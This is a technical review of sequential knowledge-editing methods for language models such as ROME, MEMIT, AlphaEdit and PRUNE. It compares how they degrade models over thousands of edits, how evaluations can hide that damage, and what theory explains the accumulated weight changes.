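Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT in 2022 and used it to insert 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J with one joint update. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 26.4% to 96.7%, while accuracy on randomly chosen unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they inserted the same facts one at a time with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

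MEMIT's 26.6% accuracy on unrelated questions could hide damage, because the unedited model already got 73% of them wrong and the score doesn't change when one wrong answer replaces another. But ROME's 0.9% shows that the test can detect a broken model, and by that standard MEMIT's model still worked.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* that MEMIT breaks GPT-J when edits are made one at a time. They took facts from CounterFact, never edited the same subject twice, and repeatedly checked whether the model still recalled its earlier edits and could still do four simple language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. For about 1,400 edits, GPT-J forgot earlier edits slowly and kept its scores on the four tasks, but then it abruptly forgot a large share of its edits.

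With ROME, the sudden phase came sooner, after 100 to 1,000 edits depending on the sample of facts, and performance on the language tasks fell too. ROME's neighbourhood score fell steadily before that point, even though almost every new edit succeeded. In GPT2-XL, MEMIT destroyed the ability to recognise paraphrases long before the sudden phase, so a model can lose one skill while its results on other tests still look normal.

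Gupta and colleagues also looked for the edits that triggered ROME's collapses. Applying just one of these "disabling edits" to a fresh model was enough to cripple it. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. They still counted as successes, because the model preferred the new answer to the old one. With MEMIT, however, the edit that triggered collapse after a long sequence did no such harm when it was applied first.

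Other groups reported related problems in the same year. According to Ren and colleagues, who review this work, Gu and colleagues found that editing as little as 1% of a model's parameters can harm unrelated tasks, and Yang and colleagues traced ROME's collapses to excessively large updates.

### Newer models, one edit at a time

Ren and colleagues' own 2026 benchmark applies a range of editors to more recent models. They let each model answer freely and had a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge whether the answer meant the same as the expected one. Its judgements matched human ones in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

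On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with zsRE facts edited one at a time using ROME, the model answered 80% of the edited questions correctly after one edit, 73% after 10, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. With MEMIT, accuracy was 71% after 500 edits and zero after 1,000. With AlphaEdit, which restricts its updates, accuracy declined from 83% after one edit to 74% after 1,000 and 69% after the full dataset. After the full dataset, ROME, MEMIT, the adapter method AdaLoRA and MEND, which trains a separate network to compute weight changes, all scored zero on every measure. AdaLoRA failed here, but the MMLU score of the cautiously tuned LoRA in Anand's experiments held up through 1,000 edits, so the settings probably matter as much as the method.

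It is uncertain exactly when MEMIT collapsed. In a further experiment on the same model and dataset, Ren and colleagues added the relevant facts to the prompts of edited models, and the MEMIT model still scored zero after 500 edits. This is hard to reconcile with the other run, in which the model answered 71% of edited questions without those facts in the prompt. Either the two runs collapsed at different points or one of the figures is wrong. The safest reading is that MEMIT failed somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits.

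Reasoning declined in a similar way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, averaged 53.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ten ROME edits lowered this to 50.7%, and 100 lowered it to zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the average was 53.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each, the model's score fell with AlphaEdit from 28.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give. The drop amounts to eight questions and could be due to chance.

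AlphaEdit's resilience did not extend to every model or setting. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, sequential editing left its success rate at or near zero. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing one regularisation constant from 10 to 1 cut its success rate from 67% to 37% on zsRE and from 20% to zero on a second dataset, which covers popular Wikipedia subjects.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues included SCR, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and instead retrieves relevant stored facts and adds them to the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR answered 84% of the edited questions correctly, compared with AlphaEdit's 69%. On questions that require the new fact as one step in a longer inference, it scored 46% to AlphaEdit's 9%. Three of the five researchers had created SCR, but a favourable choice of settings is unlikely to explain so large a gap. SCR roughly doubled the time per answer.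 It also had side effects, since after the full dataset of edits its output on unrelated prompts matched the unedited model's exactly in only 46% of cases.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

AlphaEdit's original evaluation stopped at 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) ran the official code in batches of 100 and reproduced the published scores after 2,000 CounterFact edits. On Llama-3-8B, 99% of the edits succeeded and the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The study then continued to 10,000 edits.

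At 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models. Efficacy on CounterFact only compares two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The neighbourhood scores were also close to 50%. But by 10,000 edits, efficacy had recovered to 97.8% in GPT-J and 69.4% in Llama-3-8B, while it stayed near 48% in GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B.

Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real. A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems at least as likely, because four models reached almost the same score at the same checkpoint and GPT-J showed no matching collapse on general language tasks.

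Benchmarks run after every 1,000 edits give better evidence of decline. Llama-3-8B initially scored above 0.8 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but its score dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. Its MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. These final scores are worse than guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. XSTest mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. The model's score on it also fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, so factual edits can evidently disturb safety behaviour too.

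Other models failed much earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, 2,000 edits cut accuracy on unrelated zsRE facts from 12.4% to 0.5%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this happened because AlphaEdit's calculation ignores the extra normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward block. In Anand's tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had fallen almost to chance on MMLU by 1,000 edits. A safe number of edits for one model is therefore a poor predictor of a safe number for another.

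### The same edits in a different order

An experiment by Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* shows how much the order of edits can matter. Their method, OVE, stops a model from reproducing a passage of its training text. Each update changes what one neuron of the feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, which is a rank-one change to W. Suppressing one passage takes at most five updates in the main setting, or at most 20 in a stronger one.

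When the same 100 requests were applied to OLMo-7B in three different orders, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by an average of only 1.3 from its original 16.6 after the first 50. After all 100, it was 18.1 in one order, 66.1 in another and 124.2 in the third. With 20 updates per request, the three perplexities were 24.7, 26.5 and 764.0. An older method called REVS kept perplexity between 17.8 and 19.2 in every order, but it left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for OVE with five updates.

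Someone who tested only the first order would have reported that the sequence of 100 edits was harmless. The averages are also misleading. OVE's mean rise with 20 updates was 255, but no individual run had a rise close to that.

| Source | Model and editor | Edits | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, MEMIT | 10,000 in one batch | Accuracy on random unrelated facts | 27.0% → 26.6% |
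| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J, ROME | 10,000, one at a time | Accuracy on random unrelated facts | 27.0% → 0.9% |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-J, MEMIT | 2,000, one at a time | Recall of earlier edits | Sudden loss after about 1,400 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ROME | 50, one at a time | Edited facts answered correctly | 80% after one edit, 2% after 50 |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 1,000, one at a time | Edited facts answered correctly | 79% after one edit, 0% after 1,000 |
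| Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ROME | 100, one at a time | Five mathematics benchmarks | 53.5% → 0% |
| Ren and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AlphaEdit | 100, one at a time | Five mathematics benchmarks | 53.5% → 53.1% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Neighbourhood score | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| Suresh and Hariharan | Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 10,000, tested every 1,000 | BoolQ | Above 0.8 → below 0.1 |
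| Hakimi and colleagues | OLMo-7B, OVE with five updates | 100, one at a time | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.6 → 18.1, 66.1 or 124.2, depending on order |

### How tests hide damage

The best-known problem is teacher forcing, which inflated editing success in the evaluations that Yang and colleagues re-examined. Hakimi and colleagues saw the same effect when searching for passages that OLMo-7B had memorised. With teacher forcing, 6,831 passages seemed to be memorised. Only 634 passed when the model had to write the continuation itself, although that test also required a closer match.

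An edit has more chances to fail in a reasoning model. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", but then reasoned its way to Clovis I and gave that as its answer, so a test of the first word alone would have recorded a success.

An edited model can also get good probability scores while generating incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan matched AlphaEdit's published efficacy and neighbourhood scores, but their edited models produced incoherent text. Part of the problem was in the official code, which seemed to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. Replacing that code brought the unedited model's scores for generated text closer to the published ones, but the edited models' text was still incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the editing or a remaining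 bug was responsible.

Test results also depend on how the test is worded. Gupta and colleagues edited zsRE facts using questions, then tested the same facts as unfinished sentences. About 70% of the edits that had worked for the questions failed this second test. After one edit, the model gave 1904 when asked for Martha Neumark's date of birth, but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

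The way a model picks its tokens can change which editor looks better. When OLMo-7B always chose its top-scoring token, it still reproduced 12.6% of the passages edited with REVS and 14.5% of those edited with OVE. When Hakimi and colleagues generated 21 outputs per passage, some by random sampling, they could recover 32.0% of the passages edited with REVS and 24.5% of those edited with OVE.

A locality test measures damage only on the inputs it includes. After single OVE requests, accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Hakimi and colleagues also collected other contexts in which the correct next token was one that the edit had suppressed. There, the model lost 19% of its previously correct predictions, or 53% with 20 updates per request. The measured damage also depends on the dataset. After sequential AlphaEdit edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's locality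 score in Ren and colleagues' benchmark fell from 14.3% to 8.4% on zsRE and from 30.2% to 1.3% on the dataset of popular subjects.

The scores need to be compared with those starting values. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the unedited model, which would give that model 100%, but it scores 14.3%, which shows that their main score counts correct answers instead. The drop to 8.4% after editing with AlphaEdit therefore means that the model gave about 41% fewer correct answers to unrelated questions, not that 92% of its unrelated answers were ruined. A separate check did compare outputs before and after editing, and only 1.3% matched exactly. This test is very strict, since one different token counts as a failure, but it comes closest to measuring change itself.

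Comparison with the unedited baseline can also make an editor look better than it is. Llama-3-8B's efficacy rose from 7.8% before any edit to 49.0% after 5,000 edits, but a model with no knowledge at all would score just as high.

Locality scores need to be read alongside the edit success rate, because an editor that does nothing has perfect locality. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WISE, which stores edits in a separate copy of some weights, ended with a zsRE locality of 10.3%, higher than AlphaEdit's. But the model answered only 2.8% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 2.7% before editing.

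### Do the theoretical quantities track damage?

If a quantity from perturbation theory reliably rose before a model failed, people editing the model could monitor it and run fewer tests. Ren and colleagues tested Rₖ for this purpose. Rₖ is the change in a hidden state along one direction, divided by the state's normal variation along that direction. At each checkpoint of a sequential editing run, they took the median Rₖ in every edited layer and averaged these medians. They then calculated the rank correlation between the averages and the editing scores.

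For ROME, the correlation of Rₖ with success on edited facts was −0.86, and with locality it was −0.91. For MEMIT, the correlations were −0.96 and −0.73. For AlphaEdit, they were −0.20 and 0.03, so Rₖ was not a useful warning sign for the editor that people are most likely to use for long sequences. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's restrictions on its updates may explain the difference.

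Even the strong correlations are weak evidence. The published p-values correspond to only nine checkpoints per editor, and the checkpoints are not independent, since each model contains all the edits of the one before. Rₖ tends to rise and performance tends to fall as a run continues, so anything else that grows with the number of edits would also correlate with the damage.

The number of edits itself is the obvious comparison. Using the eight checkpoints for which Ren and colleagues print scores, its rank correlations with success on edited facts come out as follows:

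| Editor | Correlation with median Rₖ | Correlation with number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.90 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | −0.68 |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because they come from slightly different checkpoints and the printed scores are rounded. But Rₖ clearly adds little to a simple count for ROME and MEMIT, and the count does better than Rₖ for AlphaEdit.

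A more convincing test would run many sequences with different facts and orders, and compare them after the same number of edits. If the runs with the highest Rₖ were also the most damaged, the number of edits could not explain the difference. Takahashi and colleagues came close to this design by comparing single ROME edits. The distance an edit moved the hidden state was a useful predictor of damage in only some of their models.

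The size of the accumulated weight change has somewhat better support as a warning of sudden collapse. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, the distance between the edited and original weights jumped at the same point where the model failed, for both ROME and MEMIT. Hakimi and colleagues measured the total distance after 100 requests and found 3.3 for REVS, 13.8 for OVE with five updates and 24.5 for OVE with 20. Perplexity rose in the same order, by an average of 2, 53 and 255. The number of updates didn't follow that order, since REVS used about 75 times as many per request as OVE with five. Three settings on one model can't establish a general threshold, but calculating the norm of an update takes very little computation.

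### A test schedule

The following schedule puts the quick tests first and the slow ones at intervals. If edits arrive one at a time, every ten can count as a batch.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before the first edit | Every test below on the unedited model, with its outputs saved |
| After each edit | The norm of the update; free answers to the edited fact, both as a question and as an unfinished sentence; other facts about the same subject; perplexity on about 100 fixed passages |
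| After each batch | A sample of earlier edits; the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts; contexts where the right next token is an edit's old or new answer; questions whose answers are in the prompt |
| After 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 edits, then every 500 | Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks; requests the model should refuse and harmless ones that resemble them; long replies, sampled several times and read by a person |

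The early checkpoints are close together because ROME fell from 43% to 2% between 20 and 50 edits. They could be further apart for an editing method that has performed better on the same model.

Every comparison should be with the original model, because comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If every edit destroyed 1% of what remained, no single step would look alarming, but only 37% would be left after 100 edits.

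The norm check is there to catch disabling edits, which moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Even a loose limit, such as ten times the median norm of earlier updates, would have stopped a typical disabling edit. The editor should set this limit, and the largest acceptable loss on each of the other tests, before starting, because it's tempting to excuse a bad result after making 900 edits.

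Small test sets can make harmless edits look damaging and can also hide real damage. Gupta and colleagues used 200 examples per task. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of five points might be chance. Asking the model the same questions before and after editing and counting the answers that changed is a more sensitive test than comparing the two overall scores.

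The editor should also keep every update. In Llama-3-8B, a rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix takes 18,432 numbers to store, compared with 58.7 million for the matrix itself. If a model passes at one checkpoint and fails 100 edits later, the editor can rebuild the version halfway between, test it, and keep halving the interval. Seven tests are enough to find the edit at which a sudden failure began. Leaving out that edit may not fix the model, because the edit that broke Gupta and colleagues' MEMIT model was harmless when applied alone. It is safer to return to the last good version and either solve for the remaining facts together or apply them in several orders and judge the plan by its worst result.

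## Why damage accumulates when edits follow one another

After N sequential edits, a layer's weight matrix is W + S, where S = ΔW₁ + … + ΔW_N, and its output for a key k has changed by Sk. The bounds for a single edit also hold for S, but they allow larger changes as S grows. How fast S grows depends on how much the updates overlap.

### How small updates add up

Treat each update as a long list of numbers, and let ⟨A, B⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries. Then

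‖S‖_F² = Σⱼ ‖ΔWⱼ‖_F² + 2 Σ ⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩

where the second sum runs over all pairs of edits. Suppose an editor makes 10,000 edits, each with a Frobenius norm of 0.1. If the updates are identical, the total norm is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000. If they are mutually orthogonal, every pair contributes zero and the total is only 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. In general, if the average cosine between pairs is ρ, the total is 0.1 × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

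| Average cosine between updates | Total norm after 100 edits | Total norm after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 316 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

An average cosine of ρ = 0.01 between edits is hard to notice after 100 edits, but after 10,000 it makes the total ten times larger than it would be with no overlap. The total grows in proportion to √N at first and to N after roughly 1/ρ edits, so a short trial can miss overlap that later dominates.

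Even updates that don't overlap eventually disturb ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, a ROME edit with average leverage has an average squared effect of ‖r‖²/14,336 on ordinary keys. If the pairwise terms cancel, the squared effects of 10,000 such edits add up to 0.70‖r‖², so the layer's output for ordinary keys moves by a root-mean-square distance of 0.84‖r‖, nearly as far as each edit moved the output for its own key.

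### Why updates overlap

A rank-one update has the form ΔWⱼ = rⱼbⱼᵀ. The column rⱼ is the direction in which the output moves, and the row bⱼᵀ determines how far each key moves it. The cosine between two such updates is the cosine between their columns multiplied by the cosine between their rows, so cosines of 0.1 between the columns and between the rows would give the 0.01 in the table.

Edits can overlap for several reasons. Facts with similar answers need similar output changes, and facts about the same subject share a key. The factor C⁻¹ in ROME's formula also steers every row towards input directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so the rows may have fewer directions in which to differ. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) measured the overlap in models that process images as well as text. Early edits changed varied sets of weights, but later ones kept changing the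 same small set. The cosine between two updates fell only slowly as the number of edits between them grew.

Ma and colleagues tracked the largest singular value of S while editing Llama-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND:

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

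If the updates had been identical, the value would have grown tenfold between 10 and 100 edits. MEND's grew ninefold, so its updates were close to aligned. MEMIT's roughly tripled, and ROME's doubled.

Overlap cannot easily explain MEMIT's jump to 935, because the individual updates had almost certainly grown. By the triangle inequality, the last 100 updates must have had an average spectral norm of at least (935 − 23.39)/100 ≈ 9.1, which is more than the norm of the first ten updates combined. Feedback is one likely reason for this growth. Once earlier edits have pushed the model's hidden states far from normal, producing the next answer takes a larger change, which pushes the hidden states further still.

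### Updates based on outdated information

ROME and MEMIT estimate the key covariance C once, from the unedited model. If all the edits are at one layer, the keys there never change, so C stays correct for ordinary text. But C barely reflects the earlier edits, because a few edited keys hardly affect an average over a large text sample. C therefore does little to stop a new edit from disturbing the earlier ones.

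In the running example, ROME's first edit changed the output for the key (1, 1) from (3, 1) to (3, 2). Suppose a second edit must add (0, 1) to the output for the key (0, 1). With the same C, ROME's formula gives a ΔW₂ with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). ΔW₂ also adds (0, 1) to the output for the first key, which becomes (3, 3). That output now overshoots its target of (3, 2) by as much as the first edit changed it.

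A joint solution can satisfy both requests. Its S has rows (0, 0) and (−0.8, 1.8), compared with (0, 0) and (0.2, 1.8) for the two separate edits. But it raises the average squared change on ordinary keys from 0.85 to 1.45, so protecting earlier edits can increase the disturbance to ordinary text.

Editing several layers adds another error. For example, editing layer 4 after layer 8 shifts the keys that reach layer 8. The earlier edit was computed for the old keys, and the stored covariance no longer describes the current ones.

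In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such outdated statistics reduce editing success in Qwen3-8B. They made 10,000 sequential edits across several layers without correcting the stored statistics for shifts caused by later edits. Editing success was 89.7% on CounterFact and 88.8% on zsRE, compared with 92.1% and 91.3% when they solved for all the facts in one batch. Computing each target value on the current model instead of the original one raised success to 93.8% and 98.3%, above the batch results.

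Rounding errors accumulate too. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of programming one update rule that are identical in exact arithmetic, so any difference in their results comes from rounding. After 10,000 CounterFact edits in 32-bit arithmetic, success was 91.3% when they recalculated S from running totals and added it to the original weights, 88.2% when they added each update to the previous weights, and 81.2% when they also updated a matrix inverse step by step.

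Outdated directions also make simple predictions of the damage less reliable. Ren and colleagues derive a law in which the disturbance along a low-variance direction of the hidden state grows in proportion to the number of edits. The law holds only if the direction stays fixed, but they report that such directions drift rapidly during sequential editing.

### PRUNE and the condition number

Ma and colleagues argue that damage accumulates because edits raise the condition number κ of the edited matrix, and a higher κ makes each further edit disturb stored associations more. Their method, PRUNE, therefore shrinks the largest singular values of S.

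Their theorem starts from an association Wk = v and asks how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same v. If W is square and invertible, the new key k̃ satisfies (W + ΔW)k̃ = v. Subtracting (W + ΔW)k = v + ΔWk gives

(W + ΔW)(k̃ − k) = −ΔWk

so ‖k̃ − k‖/‖k‖ ≤ ‖(W + ΔW)⁻¹‖₂‖ΔW‖₂. With ε = ‖ΔW‖₂/‖W‖₂, the right-hand side is at most κε/(1 − κε), provided that κε < 1. Ma and colleagues prove a more general version for matrices that are not square.

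In the running example, the key (1, 1) would have to move to about (1, 0.44) for the edited matrix to return the old value (3, 1). This is a relative movement of 0.39. The bound on this movement is 0.46 if it uses the inverse of the edited matrix and 4.7 if it uses κ.

The theorem is correct, but it bounds the wrong quantity for measuring side effects. An edit to one layer leaves the key k unchanged and changes the output by ΔWk. The theorem bounds a hypothetical movement of the key that would compensate for the edit, which does not directly limit the change in output.

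The theorem also requires k to be the shortest key that W maps to v. In language models, W has more inputs than outputs (14,336 and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B), so infinitely many keys give the same value, and the model's key may not be the shortest. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 0) maps both (1, 0) and (1, 1) to 1. Adding (0, 1) to the matrix leaves the output for the shorter key at 1 but changes the output for the longer key to 2.

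The step from the theorem to the condition number has a further problem. κ divided by ‖W‖₂ is 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value, so the largest singular value cancels out of κε. It also cancels from every term of the general theorem. Ma and colleagues found that edits raised the largest singular value while the smallest barely changed. This raises κ but not the bound for a further update of a given size.

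Nor does κ reliably indicate whether outputs have changed:

- In the running example, ROME's edit lowers κ from 3 to 3.01/1.79 ≈ 1.68, although it changes the output for almost every key.
- Multiplying W by any orthogonal matrix leaves all its singular values, and therefore κ, unchanged. If that matrix is −I, every output reverses its sign.
- If a model only uses keys along the first coordinate, replacing diag(3, 1) with diag(3, 0.001) raises κ from 3 to 3,000 without changing any output the model uses.

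The evidence that κ tracks damage is correlational. In Llama-2-7B, κ rose steeply around when general abilities collapsed, but both changes occurred as the number of edits grew, as with the Rₖ measurements. For MEMIT and MEND, the curves come from only one randomly chosen matrix of the several edited.

### What PRUNE's results show

PRUNE computes the singular values of S and leaves those no larger than σ₁(W) as they are. It replaces each larger value σ with

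σ₁(W) + log_a(σ/σ₁(W))

where a is a constant between 1.2 and e. If σ₁(W) were 10 and a were e, MEMIT's 935 would shrink to 14.5. (With a = 1.2 and σ₁(W) below about 5.5, the formula slightly enlarges values just above σ₁(W), which is the opposite of its purpose.)

This often preserved abilities that ordinary editing destroyed. Ma and colleagues made 200 ROME edits to Llama-2-7B that changed the definitions of concepts:

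| Score (%) | ROME | ROME with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0 | 72.9 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 0 | 22.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0 | 46.2 |
| Editing success | 10.1 | 35.8 |
| Locality | 5.3 | 46.7 |

The 46.2% is no better than guessing between two answers, but the other results show a benefit. After 500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL with ROME, editing success was 84.6% when PRUNE was applied repeatedly and 56.8% when it was applied once at the end.

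These experiments show that shrinking a very large S can protect a model. They do not isolate the effect of the condition number, because clipping also reduces the norm of S and the size of the output changes that S causes. The theorem supports the simpler explanation that reducing the size of S protects the model, since its bound depends on the size of the update.

The benefit also runs out after many edits. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *DeltaEdit* that after 3,000 edits with PRUNE, GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer first for only 7.9% of CounterFact edits, and Llama-3-8B did so for none. Liu and colleagues applied PRUNE and three similar corrections to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits. Each delayed the collapse by at most a few hundred edits.

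### When the edited layers dominate

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) focus on the norm of the edited matrices. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. The norms grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and to about twice their original size with AlphaEdit. By the triangle inequality, the norm of MEMIT's S was therefore more than nine times that of the original W.

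They report that no update lowered the norm. Liu and colleagues, who applied edits one at a time, found that the norm sometimes fell sharply between steps, especially in GPT-J. Both groups saw a strong upward trend, but the norm does not always rise at every step.

Larger weights in one layer can leave the other layers with little influence, because each block adds its output to the hidden state and a final normalisation step then scales the sum to a fixed length. If two perpendicular contributions both have length 1, each has length 0.71 after the sum is normalised to length 1. If the first grows to 10, the second shrinks to 0.10, even though the layer that produced it hasn't changed.

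Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured this imbalance on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. In the unedited model, the feed-forward block in layer 8 accounted for about 1% of the summed norms of all attention and feed-forward outputs. Its share rose to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT, and MEMIT's edited layers together accounted for 85%. They call this "importance hacking" and suggest that edits succeed partly because the edited layers override information from elsewhere, and that general abilities fail for the same reason.

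To test their explanation, they added a penalty on the norm of S to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one for 85.7% of edits with the penalty, compared with 49.7%, no better than chance, without it. The penalty also preserved the model's general abilities for much longer. It helped EMMET (a batched version of ROME) and AlphaEdit much less, so norm growth is probably not the only cause of collapse.

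The penalty reduces every effect of a large S, so the test does not show that dominance in the hidden state is the mechanism. A more specific test would be to rescale the edited layers' outputs to their original average length and check whether the lost abilities return.

They also attribute the damage to editors making new answers too probable. Unedited Llama-3-8B gave correct answers to factual prompts an average probability of 0.49, but edited answers averaged 0.77 after MEMIT and 0.99 after EMMET. Higher probabilities generally require a larger output change r, and an edit's average squared effect on ordinary keys grows with ‖r‖². Stopping the search for v∗ as soon as the new answer ranked first in every test context lowered MEMIT's average to 0.41. With this change alone, the share of edits for which the model preferred the new answer to the old one after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7%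 to 65.8%.

### Interference between edits

Cao and colleagues study what later edits do to earlier ones. For the key kₑ of an edit e, they define its "superimposed noise" as

‖Skₑ‖² − ‖ΔWₑkₑ‖²

With each update written as rⱼbⱼᵀ, this becomes the sum, over all pairs (i, j) except (e, e), of

(bᵢᵀkₑ)(rᵢᵀrⱼ)(bⱼᵀkₑ)

The first and third factors measure how strongly edits i and j respond to a key that belongs to edit e. The middle factor measures how much the two edits' changes to the output overlap.

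Making the output changes orthogonal removes the formula's terms with i ≠ j, but each of the other edits still contributes (bᵢᵀkₑ)²‖rᵢ‖², so the noise can still grow in proportion to N, though no longer to N². In Llama-3-8B, at most 4,096 non-zero output changes can be mutually orthogonal, because each has only 4,096 entries.

Later edits can reverse an earlier one even when the noise is zero. If edit e changes the output by (1, 0) and later edits change it by (−2, 0), the total change is (−1, 0), the opposite of the intended change. The noise is zero because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same squared length.

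Cao and colleagues found that editing success fell as the average noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. Both quantities changed with the number of edits, so this alone doesn't show that noise caused the decline. Their better evidence comes from changing the output vectors while keeping AlphaEdit's formula for the rows. Whenever the accumulated change at a new key was unusually large, their method, DeltaEdit, searched for an output change nearly perpendicular to the main output directions of S.

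After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer ranked first for 93.9% of edits, compared with 77.1% for AlphaEdit. Locality was 34.2%, compared with 17.6% for AlphaEdit. (The gain in success is 43.5 points in the paper's text but 16.8 in its table.) In GPT-2 XL, success rose from 85.9% to 93.8% although the noise fell only modestly, so noise probably accounts for only part of the improvement. On zsRE, where answers resemble one another less, the two methods performed almost equally.

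### Linear, logarithmic or bounded growth

*BetaEdit* (2026) compared two treatments of past edits and includes a theorem that taking past edits into account reduces the accumulated weight change. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues added growth rates by proving upper limits on the growth of an edited matrix under these two treatments and others.

Let K₀ hold the ordinary keys that the editor wants to protect. Both sequential rules have the form

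W_t = W_{t−1} + r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

One rule ignores earlier edits and uses A_t = K₀K₀ᵀ + k_tk_tᵀ. A second protects them by adding the keys of all earlier edits to A_t. A third solves for all edits so far as if they had arrived in one batch.

Suppose that no residual r_t is longer than c_r, no key is longer than c_k, and the mean square of the keys is at least m in every direction. The added norm is then at most:

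- c_r t/(2√λ), if the editor ignores earlier edits, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each update has a fixed maximum size, and the sizes add up.
- (c_r c_k/m)(1 + log t), if the editor protects earlier edits. A_t grows in proportion to t, so the t-th update is at most c_r c_k/(mt), and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + log t.
- c_r c_k/m, if the editor solves for all edits jointly. The norms of the key and residual matrices each grow at most as √t, and the factor 1/(mt) from A_t⁻¹ cancels that growth.

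Liu and colleagues show that these rates can occur using a model with a single weight, where every key, every residual and K₀K₀ᵀ equal 1. After 10,000 edits, the weight has risen by 5,000 if the editor ignores earlier edits, by 8.8 if it protects them, and by 1.0 if it solves for all the edits jointly.

The example depends on the residual staying at 1. If the editor measures the residual from the current weight, each request's target is 1 above the model's current output, so the target rises with each edit. If every request had the same target, the total rise could not exceed 1 under any of the three rules.

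The same point applies to full matrices. The joint solution can be written as

W_t = W_{t−1} + (v_t − W_{t−1}k_t)k_tᵀA_t⁻¹

where A_t includes the earlier keys. This is exactly the protective rule with the residual measured from the current weights. The two rules differ only if the editor measures the residual another way, for example from the original weights without subtracting what earlier edits have already done at k_t. Anyone implementing a sequential editor should therefore check how it calculates the residual, because the theorem's general condition on the residual's size leaves that open.

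The constants also make the limits unsuitable as numerical guarantees. Many key directions are almost unused, so m can be very small and 1/m very large. In Llama-3-8B, fewer than 14,336 edited keys cannot cover every direction, so the condition on m can hold only if the ordinary keys in K₀ cover the rest.

A more serious problem is that c_r and c_k may not stay fixed. With a protective version of MEMIT, the weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, and performance collapsed at the same time. Logarithmic growth with fixed constants could not produce such a jump. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that keys and residuals can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse, so the theorem does not cover this feedback, which seems to cause the final failure.

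Their experiments still support the ranking. Over 10,000 edits applied one at a time, editors that ignored earlier edits failed within a few hundred, while protective ones lasted for thousands. The joint method was the most stable, and settings between the rules gave intermediate results. In Qwen3-8B, its results on CounterFact were:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
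| Editing success | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Locality | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 70.5% |
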